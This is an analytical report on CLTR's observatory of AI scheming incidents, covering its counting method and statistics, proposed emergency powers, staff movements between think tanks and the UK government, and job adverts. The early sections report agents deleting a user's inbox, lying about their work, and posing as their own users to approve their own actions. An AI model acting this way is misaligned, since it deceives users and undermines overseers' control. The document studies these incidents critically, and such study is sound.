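The count depends on a language model's judgement because three million posts are too many to read by hand. To check that judgement, two experts scored 52 posts on the same scale, and nine models then scored the same posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which allows for chance, penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The two experts scored 0.70 with each other, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.77 with the experts' agreed scores. This suggests the model was about as reliable as another expert on these posts.

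But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include plenty of good examples, which are rare among the posts the model had to score. If the model gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 400, it would produce about 450 false reports, or half of the 895. A test on 52 posts would probably miss an error that rare. The model may also have scored some relevant posts too low, because the researchers told it to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure.

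Merging the posts also needed judgement. The 112 posts about one deleted inbox, the most famous case, were correctly merged into a single incident, but the final review split five posts about a coding tool into five incidents. The researchers themselves described one of these as a round-up of several events and two as later reports of events already on the list. The oldest event also looks like one that the press had covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such mistakes make little difference to a total of 698, but they show that the date of an incident may only be the date when someone posted about it.

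### Calculating the fivefold rise

The observatory's best-known finding is that incidents rose almost fivefold in five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, an increase far too large to be random variation.

The rise in incidents could have reflected more discussion of AI, so the researchers compared it with the growth in two kinds of post. Posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7 times and negative posts about AI in general increased 1.3 times, both less than incidents did. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month. Adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, the estimate implies growth of roughly 27% a month, so increased discussion explains only part of the rise.

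The comparison also helps with the coding problem, because if the model mislabelled a fixed share of irrelevant posts, its false reports should have grown only about as fast as the posts did.

However, the number of posts about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it, and a worse measure of how much they use agents. Between November and March, companies and volunteers released several models and tools designed to act on a user's behalf. An agent has many more chances than a chatbot to delete something or lie about its work, and it tends to leave a written record that makes a convincing screenshot. Incidents could have grown faster than general complaints for these reasons alone.

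Publicity has a similar effect. Merging 112 posts about an inbox removes the repetition, but thousands of people have still learned that such behaviour is worth posting about. CLTR's own press coverage may now have the same effect.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| | October | March, same failure rate | March, lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 5,000,000 |
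| Tasks in which the agent misbehaves | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Incidents that users post with good evidence | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Incidents the observatory counts | 50 | 250 | 250 |

The observatory would report a fivefold rise in both versions of March, though the agents are no worse than before in one and twice as reliable in the other. Actual incidents have still risen two and a half times, which matters to anyone who has to deal with the damage. But a regulator can't tell from the count whether new models behave worse than old ones, because that requires the incident rate.

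### CLTR's caveats and replies

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They write that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the rise, and that their method can't measure how inclined a model is to scheme. That would require knowing how many times a model could have schemed and didn't, and only the companies have anything like that information. They also call X a skewed sample, with too many technology professionals and too few people using AI in places such as hospitals and schools.

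CLTR defends its incident data mainly by comparing it with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The medicines regulator can't be sure of every report either, but it learns a lot from the pattern. This is a fair defence of collecting the data, but the regulator can demand answers from the manufacturer when it sees a suspicious pattern, while CLTR often has little more than a screenshot and a stranger's account of it.

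CLTR also argues that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than its count, because many users never post and companies often forbid staff to share their work. This is very likely right, but it doesn't show whether incidents are becoming more common, since the share that people post may have changed.

The observatory can only find deception that somebody noticed. If an agent falsifies its work and gets away with it, nobody takes a screenshot. The count could therefore fall while the danger grows, if AI systems become better at hiding what they do, so officials shouldn't find a low number very reassuring.

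CLTR's evidence better supports the narrower claim that misaligned behaviour happens outside the laboratory. A few well-documented cases are enough to show this, whatever the rate. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports Shaffer Shane's view that people sometimes think such behaviour occurs only in tests. For a minister deciding whether the subject deserves attention at all, the cases may be more useful than the fivefold rise.

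### The counts since March

CLTR published an update on 28 August 2026, and the press reported that incidents had nearly doubled in a month. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the most detailed figures. With the study's own figures added, the daily averages are as follows:

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
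| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The doubling looks less dramatic here. By June the daily average had fallen to about half its late-winter level, and in July it roughly recovered. The latest 30 days set a record, but it was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

People were probably using agents more in July than in March. If so, the number of incidents posted per use had fallen. Perhaps the agents had improved, or users had grown used to their misbehaviour and stopped posting about it. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August.

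The observatory has also found that a growing proportion of incidents involve more severe deception or conflict with what users wanted, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Some systems, for example, posed as their own users to approve their own actions. Most incidents still did no significant harm. Wider use explains a rising total more easily than a rising share of severe cases, since it should produce more minor incidents too. But users may also be more likely to post shocking incidents, which would raise the share of severe cases.

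### From scheming to loss of control

CLTR has changed what it calls the incidents it counts. In their study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted "scheming-related incidents". An incident could qualify if the system's behaviour was either misaligned or covert, although scheming itself requires both. By August the same kind of event was being called a loss-of-control incident. According to Eastern Eye, the observatory defines this as a case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour.

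That is much broader than what most officials and researchers mean by loss of control. In the study itself, the researchers describe a loss-of-control scenario as one in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that lies about having saved a file, or jumps a booking queue for its user, falls far short of this, because its user can usually switch it off.

CLTR counts small incidents because they may be precursors of large ones, as near misses are in aviation. This is sensible, but the label "loss of control" can mislead. A minister who reads that there were 300 loss-of-control incidents in July may picture 300 systems that nobody could stop. The wording has already spread to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry that carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

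### Emergency powers

CLTR proposed how government should respond to a serious incident before it had its own incident counts. Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, dates CLTR's report to 25 September 2025. CLTR argued that the government lacked the legal powers to step in during an AI crisis and was relying on voluntary promises from companies. It wanted ministers to fix this in the AI bill they were then expected to introduce.

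CLTR modelled its plan on British policy for biological threats. The government would get information about coming dangers, require companies and departments to manage the known ones, and rehearse its response with the leading AI companies. In an emergency, ministers would be able to do three things:

- obtain information from an AI company
- direct what the company does
- restrict access to a model, if nothing milder would work

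Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the government. CLTR wanted a published national AI Security Strategy too, so that someone would be accountable for the whole plan.

CLTR drew on Covid to argue that governments should prepare for unlikely but very damaging disasters. Acting early also makes sense because good law is hard to write during a crisis. Ministers already have broad powers to make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but only when a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen. The most useful time to demand information from an AI company may be earlier, when nobody is sure what is going wrong.

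A power to shut off access to AI systems also raises practical difficulties. The companies that run the leading models are mostly American, so a British order might cut off British users without stopping the system elsewhere. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. As hospitals, banks and government departments come to depend on AI services, switching one off could do more harm than the incident itself, particularly if the alarm is false. Powers to get information and direct a company are easier to defend on practical grounds.

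Under this plan, the observatory could alert officials to incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that public posts could reveal an incident within minutes, whereas the European Union's AI law gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious one. Officials might respond with anything from a meeting with the developer to emergency powers. A few posts on X would be a very weak basis for restricting a service, so officials would first need to check them against the company's records. This need is probably the best argument for CLTR's milder powers. In August, according to The News International, the observatory repeated both parts of the plan, calling for companies to disclose serious incidents and for governments to have powers to restrict AI services temporarily.

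### What officials did with the research

The clearest official response is a grant from AISI's Challenge Fund, which supports outside research. It paid for the prototype observatory and for writing up the results. CLTR had asked DSIT in 2024 to consider a pilot incident database, and less than two years later AISI, which is part of DSIT, was paying CLTR to build something similar. The grant is a better sign of influence than most of the similarities between CLTR's reports and official strategies, because the government spent money on the idea. But the department did not get the team of investigators that Shaffer Shane had wanted, and the observatory has no power to demand anything from companies.

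A grant also doesn't mean that AISI agrees with the findings. All three researchers worked for CLTR, yet the law firm Trowers & Hamlins attributed the results to CLTR and AISI together, and Eastern Eye called the observatory a government-backed project. These descriptions make CLTR's numbers seem more official than they are. They also obscure the awkward fact that one part of government pays for evidence that a think tank then uses to lobby other parts.

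Ministers were more cautious about new powers. In December 2025, less than three months after CLTR's report on emergencies, Narayan answered a question on loss of control by pointing to AISI's research. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked how his department defined loss of control, and identified a real gap, because a duty to report it would mean very different things under CLTR's broad definition and the usual narrow one.

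Burnham came closer to CLTR's position in November 2026, when he said that developers should report incidents quickly. CLTR had been asking for something like this for more than two years, but so had many others, and the European Union had already made it law. Burnham was seeking an international agreement, whereas CLTR had asked for duties and powers in a British act.

Some MPs have wanted to go further and let the Secretary of State disable AI operations in real time, whether a person was misusing the system or the system was acting harmfully by itself, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*. This resembles the last of CLTR's three powers, but a kill switch is an old and obvious idea that MPs could have got from many places, including ControlAI's briefings. CLTR's version would also let a minister question the company and give it instructions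 before cutting off everyone who uses its model.

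## Career records: who moved between these organisations and government

Officials can ignore a report from outside. Someone who works in the department can bring the same knowledge to every meeting and every draft, so organisations like CLTR have tried to get people into government as well as papers. Supporters and critics both point to people who made the move, but they often run together three different claims:

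- An organisation placed someone in government, by lending its own employee or arranging the post.
- An organisation trained someone whom the government later hired.
- Someone in government once worked for the organisation, perhaps several jobs ago.

A placement is good evidence that the organisation caused the move. Training by the organisation may have helped the person get the job, though they might have got it anyway. Having once worked at the organisation is much weaker evidence, because people in a small field tend to have worked at several of the same places.

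### How a secondment works

*Civil Service Secondments*, a Civil Service Careers guide for applicants, says a secondee usually stays on their home organisation's payroll and the department repays the cost, including pension contributions. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) says the department also pays VAT, because it is treated as buying a service. The department and the home organisation can agree other terms.

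The repayment may not cover the whole salary. DSIT repays the employers of its own part-time fellows only up to the civil service rate for an equivalent job. If a think tank pays a researcher £80,000 a year and the civil service rate is £65,000, two days a week at DSIT cost the think tank £32,000 a year in salary. DSIT repays £26,000 of that, and the think tank's donors cover the other £6,000.

Other schemes share the cost differently. The government pays for all of Number 10's Innovation Fellowship, according to Imperial College London's *Secondment Opportunities in No10 Downing Street for Research Staff*. Horton (2025) reported in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* that Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute to put AI experts in a DSIT team for a year, where they would build AI tools for the public sector.

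A secondee answers day to day to the department, which agrees objectives with them and reviews their progress. They must follow the Official Secrets Act and the Civil Service Code, which requires political impartiality. But their home organisation stays in regular contact and discusses their career with them before they return, so the manager who decides their next promotion usually works outside government.

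Secondees go through the same pre-appointment checks as any new recruit, plus any security vetting the post needs. A department has to sponsor the vetting, so a think tank can't get its staff cleared in advance.

Secondees must also declare outside interests when they apply and whenever new ones arise. These include shareholdings, previous jobs, voluntary roles and any overlap between their usual job and the government one. The department records these interests and what it has done to manage the risk. Secondees may not pass on confidential information during the posting or afterwards.

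The Business Appointment Rules can restrict what former officials do for up to two years, but a secondee who returns to their old job doesn't normally have to apply for permission. According to Government Digital and Data, the department should already have used the secondment agreement to deal with any conflict of interest.

This is sensible for a university chemist, but less reassuring for someone returning to a job advising or lobbying the department they have just left. They can keep every secret and still know who makes decisions and which arguments persuade officials. DSIT even advertises this to employers, telling them they will get back someone who better understands "how to feed into policy work effectively".

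Departments appoint most permanent civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, as the law requires. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows exceptions for secondments, but these still count as recruitment and come under its rules.

| | Secondment | Open competition |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The home organisation | The civil service |
| Pay | Home organisation's salary, which the department usually repays | Civil service salary |
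| Selection | An agreement between the two organisations, sometimes after a competition among partners | An advert that any eligible person can answer |
| Length | Several months to two years, with rare extensions | Permanent or fixed-term |
| Conduct | Civil Service Code and the home organisation's own standards | Civil Service Code |
| On leaving | Normally no application needed to return to the old job | Business Appointment Rules apply |

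### What secondments achieve

*Government and academia*, the Institute for Government's 2026 study of how departments use academic research, gives three main purposes for secondments: filling gaps in a department's staff, teaching officials new methods, and bringing in a specialism that government lacks. For example, academics on secondment to the Department for Work and Pensions helped to develop training in qualitative research.

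The study also cites an interview-based evaluation of a research council's policy fellowships. The evaluation found that officials and academics came to trust each other enough for officials to bring problems to the academics and for academics to question established ways of working. People who would not normally have met also came up with unexpected ideas. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and interviewees who took part in a scheme have some reason to speak well of it.

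Secondments often go wrong because officials change jobs so frequently that the team around a secondee may not last, because nobody has time to manage the secondee, or because the two sides never agreed what the work would be. The Institute for Government found these problems more common in one-off arrangements than in schemes run by a dedicated team.

DSIT has had a team for secondments, the Expert Exchange Programme, since April 2023. It runs the department's fellowship, which gives secondees an induction, regular events and a contact outside their line management, and recruits fellows through partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. Neither CLTR nor GovAI is on DSIT's list of partners for the 2026 round, so working at either would not be enough to make someone eligible to apply. Their staff would need a separate connection to a partner or a one-off secondment,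 and one-off secondments more often have problems.

The fellowship also brings in people with no evident connection to the AI safety think tanks. Asiya Khan, an academic at the University of Plymouth, joined a DSIT team that assessed AI risks, then moved to the AI Safety Institute along with some of the team's work. Khan helped to develop ways of measuring AI harms, similar to what CLTR has wanted the government to do.

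The study's main limitation here is that it covers academics. Universities rarely take a position on how the government should regulate frontier AI, while GovAI and CLTR publish recommendations on it. Staff from GovAI and CLTR probably need less time than academics to become useful in an AI policy team, but the department has more reason to check them for conflicts of interest.

### CLTR's expert placements

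CLTR lists expert placements among the ways it helps government, but no record has been found of how many people it has placed, who they were, which departments they joined or when.

The EA Forum's entry on CLTR refers to "facilitating" placements, which could mean lending CLTR's own staff, paying for someone else's time, or introducing a specialist to an official who needed one. Introductions seem the most likely to have been common, because CLTR had only nine people in 2023 and could hardly have spared several of them for a year. Its founders were also former civil servants who knew how departments take people on.

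The record may be missing for innocent reasons, since departments seldom announce junior secondees and some of the work is sensitive. The Institute for Government could not establish how many researchers were on secondment across government either, partly because the data don't exist. But CLTR could publish a yearly total, with departments and lengths of stay, without naming anyone. Until it does, a funder should treat the placements as an activity CLTR offers rather than a result it has achieved.

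GovAI's short biography of Jess Whittlestone, who has led CLTR's AI work since 2022, lists no post in government. She therefore seems to have been an outside adviser when, as TIME reported, she spent long hours with officials in 2023.

### GovAI's secondees

Some GovAI staff spent time on secondment at DSIT and AISI in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Two others went to the OECD to support the unit that studies long-term trends. GovAI wrote that it had increased the number of staff on secondment, some of them part-time, but it didn't name them or give a total for Britain.

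Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was previously its deputy director, then went on secondment to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist before returning to GovAI. He also co-wrote *Future Proof*, published in June 2021. His biography gives no dates, so he could have drawn on the secondment to make the report's recommendations more practical, or could have argued for them inside government after publication.

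Founders Pledge also seconded Tom Barnes to government in 2024. These cases show that EA-funded organisations lent people to government, but not how much difference those people made.

In October 2024 GovAI and CLTR held a workshop on the frontier AI bill that ministers were then expected to propose. GovAI also had secondees in DSIT that year. There is no sign that they worked on the bill or that anyone broke a rule. But secondees have to declare overlaps of this kind as possible conflicts of interest, and outsiders can't judge how DSIT handled this one because secondment agreements are rarely public.

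### GovAI's fellows and alumni

GovAI has trained many more people than it has lent. Besides its three-month fellowships, it offers one-year visiting posts, whose holders it calls research scholars. It publishes where some people from both programmes went next:

| Group | Number | Destinations GovAI names |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellows, 2024 | 36 | DSIT, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, RAND, the Future of Life Institute, the French Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum |
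| Research scholars, 2024 | 14 | The EU AI Office, Demos, Google DeepMind |
| Three-month fellows, 2025 | 74 | Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI, for alumni of all programmes |

The last row comes from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The destinations are impressive, but GovAI doesn't say how many people joined each institution, so the DSIT entry could represent one fellow or ten. The table also doesn't show how many went into British government compared with those who joined AI companies or stayed in research. A table of percentages would be far more useful to a donor who wants to strengthen the civil service.

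In GovAI's first thorough survey of its alumni, the average respondent estimated that the three-month fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. The impact estimate is harder to interpret than the career estimate because respondents had no common unit for measuring impact. Alumni who did well may also have been more likely to answer, and GovAI gave no response rate alongside these averages.

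Selection is the bigger problem. GovAI had about 9,700 applicants in 2024 and hosted 36 fellows, or roughly one for every 270 applicants. Anyone who can get selected would probably have found a decent job in AI policy without the fellowship. GovAI could better estimate the fellowship's effect by following the applicants it nearly accepted. If most of them were in similar jobs two years later, the fellowship was mainly picking good people rather than making them better.

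The respondents also attributed much of the benefit to the people they met. Contacts can get someone a job sooner, but they may put that person ahead of an equally able applicant who lacks them, in which case government gains less than the fellow does. Government gains more if the contacts draw in someone who would otherwise have stayed in physics or gone to a bank, and GovAI says more mid-career people from neighbouring fields have been applying.

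### Careers in both directions

The people below moved between government and organisations that study or advise on extreme risks. Some worked at organisations that are not clearly EA-funded, such as Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Being listed here is not evidence of a person's beliefs.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Hilton | Civil service, including the Treasury | Secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations | Late 2018 |
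| Angus Mercer | Department for International Development | CLTR | Director from November 2019 |
| Sophie Dannreuther | Cabinet Office, after six other departments | CLTR | Director from December 2020 |
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI | Cabinet Office on secondment, then back to GovAI | Undated |
| Jade Leung | GovAI, then OpenAI | AISI | October 2023 |
| Tom Barnes | Founders Pledge | British government on secondment | 2024 |
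| Claire Dennis | Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, as an affiliate | AISI | 2024 |
| Henry de Zoete | Number 10 | Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, then AISI | July 2024, then August 2026 |
| John Lidiard | Civil service | GovAI | 2025 |

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), Dennis led strategy at AISI for the international report on AI safety, and another affiliate, Leonie Koessler, went to the European AI Office as a seconded expert. The newsletter states only that Dennis "joined" AISI, which does not show that she was seconded.

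At least as many of these people left government for a think tank or university as went the other way. That balance is only weak evidence, because the table contains only people with public biographies, and including GovAI's unnamed secondees would shift it towards moves into government. Still, the moves don't match the common picture of outsiders steadily filling Whitehall. CLTR began with people leaving the civil service, and their knowledge of how departments work was probably more useful to a new think tank than another researcher would have been.

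Lidiard made a similar move more recently. According to GovAI's *John Lidiard*, he advised on digital technology policy in government and supported AISI's tests of how people might misuse models before joining GovAI to study British AI policy. He brought GovAI inside experience of how the government tests AI. His departure matters because the government has so few people with that experience, though it may still benefit from his research.

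### Jade Leung

Jade Leung is the most senior example. She was head of research and partnerships at GovAI, then led OpenAI's governance team, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records that she joined AISI in October 2023 and had become its chief technology officer by May 2024.

Keir Starmer made Jade Leung his AI adviser in August 2025. Markson (2025) wrote in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she replaced Matt Clifford, reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary, and split her time between Number 10 and AISI.

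She had left CLTR's board by February 2024, but the exact date is not known, so she may still have been a director when she started at AISI. If she was, the ordinary rules would have required her to declare the directorship but not necessarily to resign.

By 2025 Leung had worked at OpenAI and spent almost two years inside government, and Starmer's office could judge her on that record, so it would be wrong to say that GovAI or CLTR placed her in Number 10. GovAI may have helped her earlier, by giving her a subject and a reputation that interested OpenAI. But she helped build GovAI, and it is just as reasonable to credit her with its success.

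Leung kept the post for about two months after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. At the end of September she stepped back from it and from her full-time job at AISI because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new team at the centre of government, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

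The new roles suggest Burnham's government still wanted her advice. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised her for building up AISI, but also for an AI agreement with Ukraine and the zones where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Much of what a prime minister's AI adviser does has little to do with extreme risk, whatever the adviser worked on before.

Burnham had not replaced her by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which briefly summarises a Guardian report. The new adviser was to cover frontier AI and its use in public services, and to prepare for AI's effects on work, particularly for new graduates.

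### Who leads AISI

Leung's career is easier to interpret beside those of her colleagues. If EA-funded organisations had been the main way into AISI, many of its leaders should have worked for one. Most seem to have come from elsewhere:

| Person | Role at AISI | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investment |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, until autumn 2025 | Civil service |
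| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, autumn 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Political adviser and entrepreneur |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Civil service |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair | GovAI and OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist and research director | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, between them |
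| Konstantin Sietzy | Deputy director in the research unit | McKinsey |

All three directors already knew government well. Ilott had run the prime minister's private office, set up the government's Covid strategy team and negotiated over Brexit, according to AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. He left AISI for a more senior AI job in DSIT, and in August 2026 the government chose him to lead the new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

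Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Transformer, which broke the news in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected his arrival to strengthen AISI's focus on national security. The institute already had a link with GCHQ, whose director had been on the advisory board since 2023. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

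De Zoete's route is more mixed. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, founded a company that helped people with household bills, and sat on the Cabinet Office's board. He then advised Rishi Sunak on AI until July 2024, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He spent the next two years connected with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, where Toby Ord, lead author of *Future Proof*, is a senior researcher. De Zoete was AISI's director in 2026, but he had helped to set the institute up before he went to Oxford.

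Burnikell's career is the clearest contrast with Leung's, as his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, mentions no think tank before he became head of safety at the taskforce that turned into AISI in 2023. He started with a civil service internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds, then joined the Fast Stream, the government's graduate scheme. He went on to work on Covid, supply chains and the programme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes.

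Ilott and Burnikell had both worked on Covid at the centre of government. Number 10 seems to have treated AI safety in 2023 partly as another urgent project, to be run by officials who had managed such projects before. For someone who wants to lead this kind of work, a good record in an unrelated crisis may be as useful as years of reading about AI.

The specialists Irving, Summerfield and Leung had technical knowledge or contacts with AI companies that career officials lacked. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its more than 100 technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", while The Star mentions only former OpenAI and Google employees. People from EA-funded groups would mostly be counted under "nonprofit", and some had joined the taskforce in 2023. AISI doesn't publish the proportion of staff from each category, so people from EA-funded groups could make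 up a much larger share of the research staff than of the leadership.

Short biographies also leave out affiliations. Neither Markson nor the Cabinet Office mentioned GovAI or CLTR when writing about Leung, although both organisations were important parts of her career. Similar links could be missing from her colleagues' biographies. AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*, for instance, says that he is on the boards of several non-profits concerned with AI security and global health, but doesn't name them. The table's count of links to EA-funded bodies is therefore a minimum.

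Even so, four people who shaped AI safety policy under Sunak in 2023 (de Zoete, Ilott, Leung and Burnikell) also had senior roles under Burnham, two changes of prime minister later. This continuity may help explain why the government stayed concerned about loss of control during the years when ministers talked mostly about growth. AISI called de Zoete and Burnikell its directors when it published their letter to Burnham in November 2026. Neither is known to have worked for GovAI or CLTR.

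## Job adverts, career advice and participants' reports: how good an entry point they are

Everyone whose career is described above had already entered the field. Job adverts give a better idea of what a newcomer faces, because employers use them to list the experience they want and the pay they offer. They are incomplete, since small organisations also hire people they know and may relax their requirements for a strong candidate.

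### What CLTR hires for

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has mostly looked for experienced people. In its first hiring round, in September 2021, it wrote that it would put talent, values and potential ahead of experience. But it wanted a head of risk management with significant policy expertise, experience of managing a team and a proven ability to lead meetings with very senior people. Few applicants could have had all that without several years in or near government.

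These are the CLTR posts with known pay:

| Post | Deadline or date | Number | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Risk Management Policy | September 2021 | 1 | £48,000–£80,000 |
| Operations Manager and Strategy Adviser | September 2021 | 1 | £38,000–£60,000 |
| AI Policy Manager or Senior Manager | June, probably 2025 | 1 or 2 | £65,388–£93,723 |
| Biosecurity Policy Manager or Senior Manager | January 2026 | 2 | £70,000–£90,000 |
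| People Operations Manager | Spring 2026 | 1 | £65,000–£70,000 |
| Strategic Communications Lead | May 2026 | 1 | £80,000–£90,000 |
| Communications Associate | May 2026 | 1 | £55,000 |
| Strategic Partnerships and Philanthropy Manager | June 2026 | 1 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| Operations Associate | July 2026 | 2 | About £55,000 |

None of the policy posts whose requirements are known was meant for a beginner. In its advert *AI Policy Manager / Senior AI Policy Manager*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) asked for experience of research, policy or advocacy in AI or a closely related field, and ideally some understanding of the British government. It would hire a second person only if it had the money and a strong enough candidate.

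The biosecurity jobs were a little more open. In *Biosecurity Policy Manager*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed "work or academic experience" and required a background in policy or advocacy only for the senior version, so someone finishing a doctorate on vaccines could have applied without ever having had a policy job. Successful candidates would spend about 60% of their time developing policy. Another 25% would go on dealing with officials and other outsiders, including leading meetings with senior civil servants, which is far more contact with government than most people get in a first job.

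CLTR advertised at least ten posts in the first half of 2026, but only three were in policy. These were the two biosecurity manager posts and a more senior biosecurity post. The others were in operations, communications and fundraising. This fits CLTR's recent work on press and public opinion, and means that much of its job growth won't help someone who wants to write policy.

The two operations associate jobs come closest to entry-level work in a policy team, since one associate would work in the AI unit and the other in the biosecurity unit. But CLTR wanted people with experience in operations, administration or project management. In its advert, *Operations Associate*, it warned that the job was "probably not right for you" if you hoped to move into policy research. Some people might move into research anyway, but it would be unwise to take the job counting on that.

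Researchers can also work for CLTR without joining its staff. CLTR's *AI policy researcher (contractor)* describes short research contracts at roughly £50 to £70 an hour, starting from three to five days spread over a month. Five days of seven and a half hours would bring in between £1,875 and £2,625. That would not support anyone for long, but it lets a researcher and a think tank find out at little expense whether they suit each other.

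### What government hires for

DSIT and AISI have advertised policy jobs at lower grades than CLTR, and some of them demand less experience:

| Post | Date | Salary | What the employer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT policy adviser, AI and society | June 2026 | £36,735–£43,020 | Analysis, clear writing and work with other people; AI knowledge optional |
| AISI engagement officer, transformative AI | Early 2026 | £40,415–£48,620 | Deep understanding of AI; government experience optional |
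| AISI strategy and delivery adviser | July 2026 | £44,620–£52,090 | Aptitude and a wish to reduce AI risks |
| AISI strategy lead | Spring 2026 | £54,415–£64,995 | Experience of advising ministers or senior officials, and of working across Whitehall |

Candidates for DSIT's *Policy Advisor* could show their analytical skills with examples from government, industry, academia or the charity sector. A think tank job would count, but so would a good dissertation or two years at a housing charity. The AI Security Institute similarly wrote in *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* that it was "not looking for a particular CV".

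The engagement officer's job offered an unusually good view of senior decision-making for its salary. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI) advert *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, the officer would work with Number 10 on a plan to reach ministers and prepare AISI's leaders for meetings with them. CLTR's policy staff spend much of their time trying to get into such meetings from outside government.

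At the next level up, AISI's advert for a *Strategy Lead* was for a "seasoned Whitehall operator". Experience of advising ministers or senior officials, which a think tank can't easily provide, was essential, while knowledge of AI policy was only desirable. A researcher with three excellent years at CLTR might therefore fall short despite knowing more about AI than the successful candidate.

CLTR pays much higher salaries than DSIT, but DSIT's larger pension contributions close a good part of the gap. DSIT contributes 28.97% of salary to a civil service pension, while CLTR matches employees' contributions up to 7%. At the bottom of the two pay ranges, the packages are almost equal. DSIT's strategy lead gets £70,179 (£54,415 in salary and £15,764 in pension contributions), and CLTR's AI policy manager gets up to £69,965 (£65,388 and up to £4,577).

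CLTR pays more than DSIT in more senior roles. DSIT expects newcomers to start at the bottom of the pay band, whereas CLTR sets pay by experience and adds a taxable wellbeing allowance of £5,000 a year, which staff can spend on anything from therapy to a gym. A pension also does little to help a 25-year-old rent a flat in London.

Nationality can matter more than any of this. DSIT would not sponsor visas for its policy adviser or AISI engagement and strategy lead posts, and civil service nationality rules exclude many foreigners. CLTR said it might sponsor visas for its policy managers. A think tank may therefore be the only realistic place to start for a Brazilian or American graduate without the right to work in Britain.

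### Fellowships for newcomers

GovAI's three-month fellowship is the best-known way into AI policy. It received 18,000 applications in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before. GovAI's director counted 74 fellows that year, but the report's section on training gives 81, which matches the growth GovAI describes. If 81 is correct, about one application in 220 succeeded, a slightly higher rate than in 2024 because GovAI had more than doubled the number of places.

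Beginners also have to compete with experienced people. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, the organisation tries to admit a good share of people early in their careers, but its cohorts have also included senior officials, senior academics, lawyers and software engineers. GovAI planned about 100 places for 2026 across London and Washington, so a British graduate's chances should improve a little if applications stop growing.

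Fellows in the research track spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose a question with a supervisor and write a report, article or similar work, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. The 2026 London fellowship paid £12,000 plus travel and meals, and sponsored visas, according to Opportunities Corners' *Apply*. That is equivalent to £48,000 a year, well above DSIT's starting salary for a policy adviser, but the fellowship lasts only three months.

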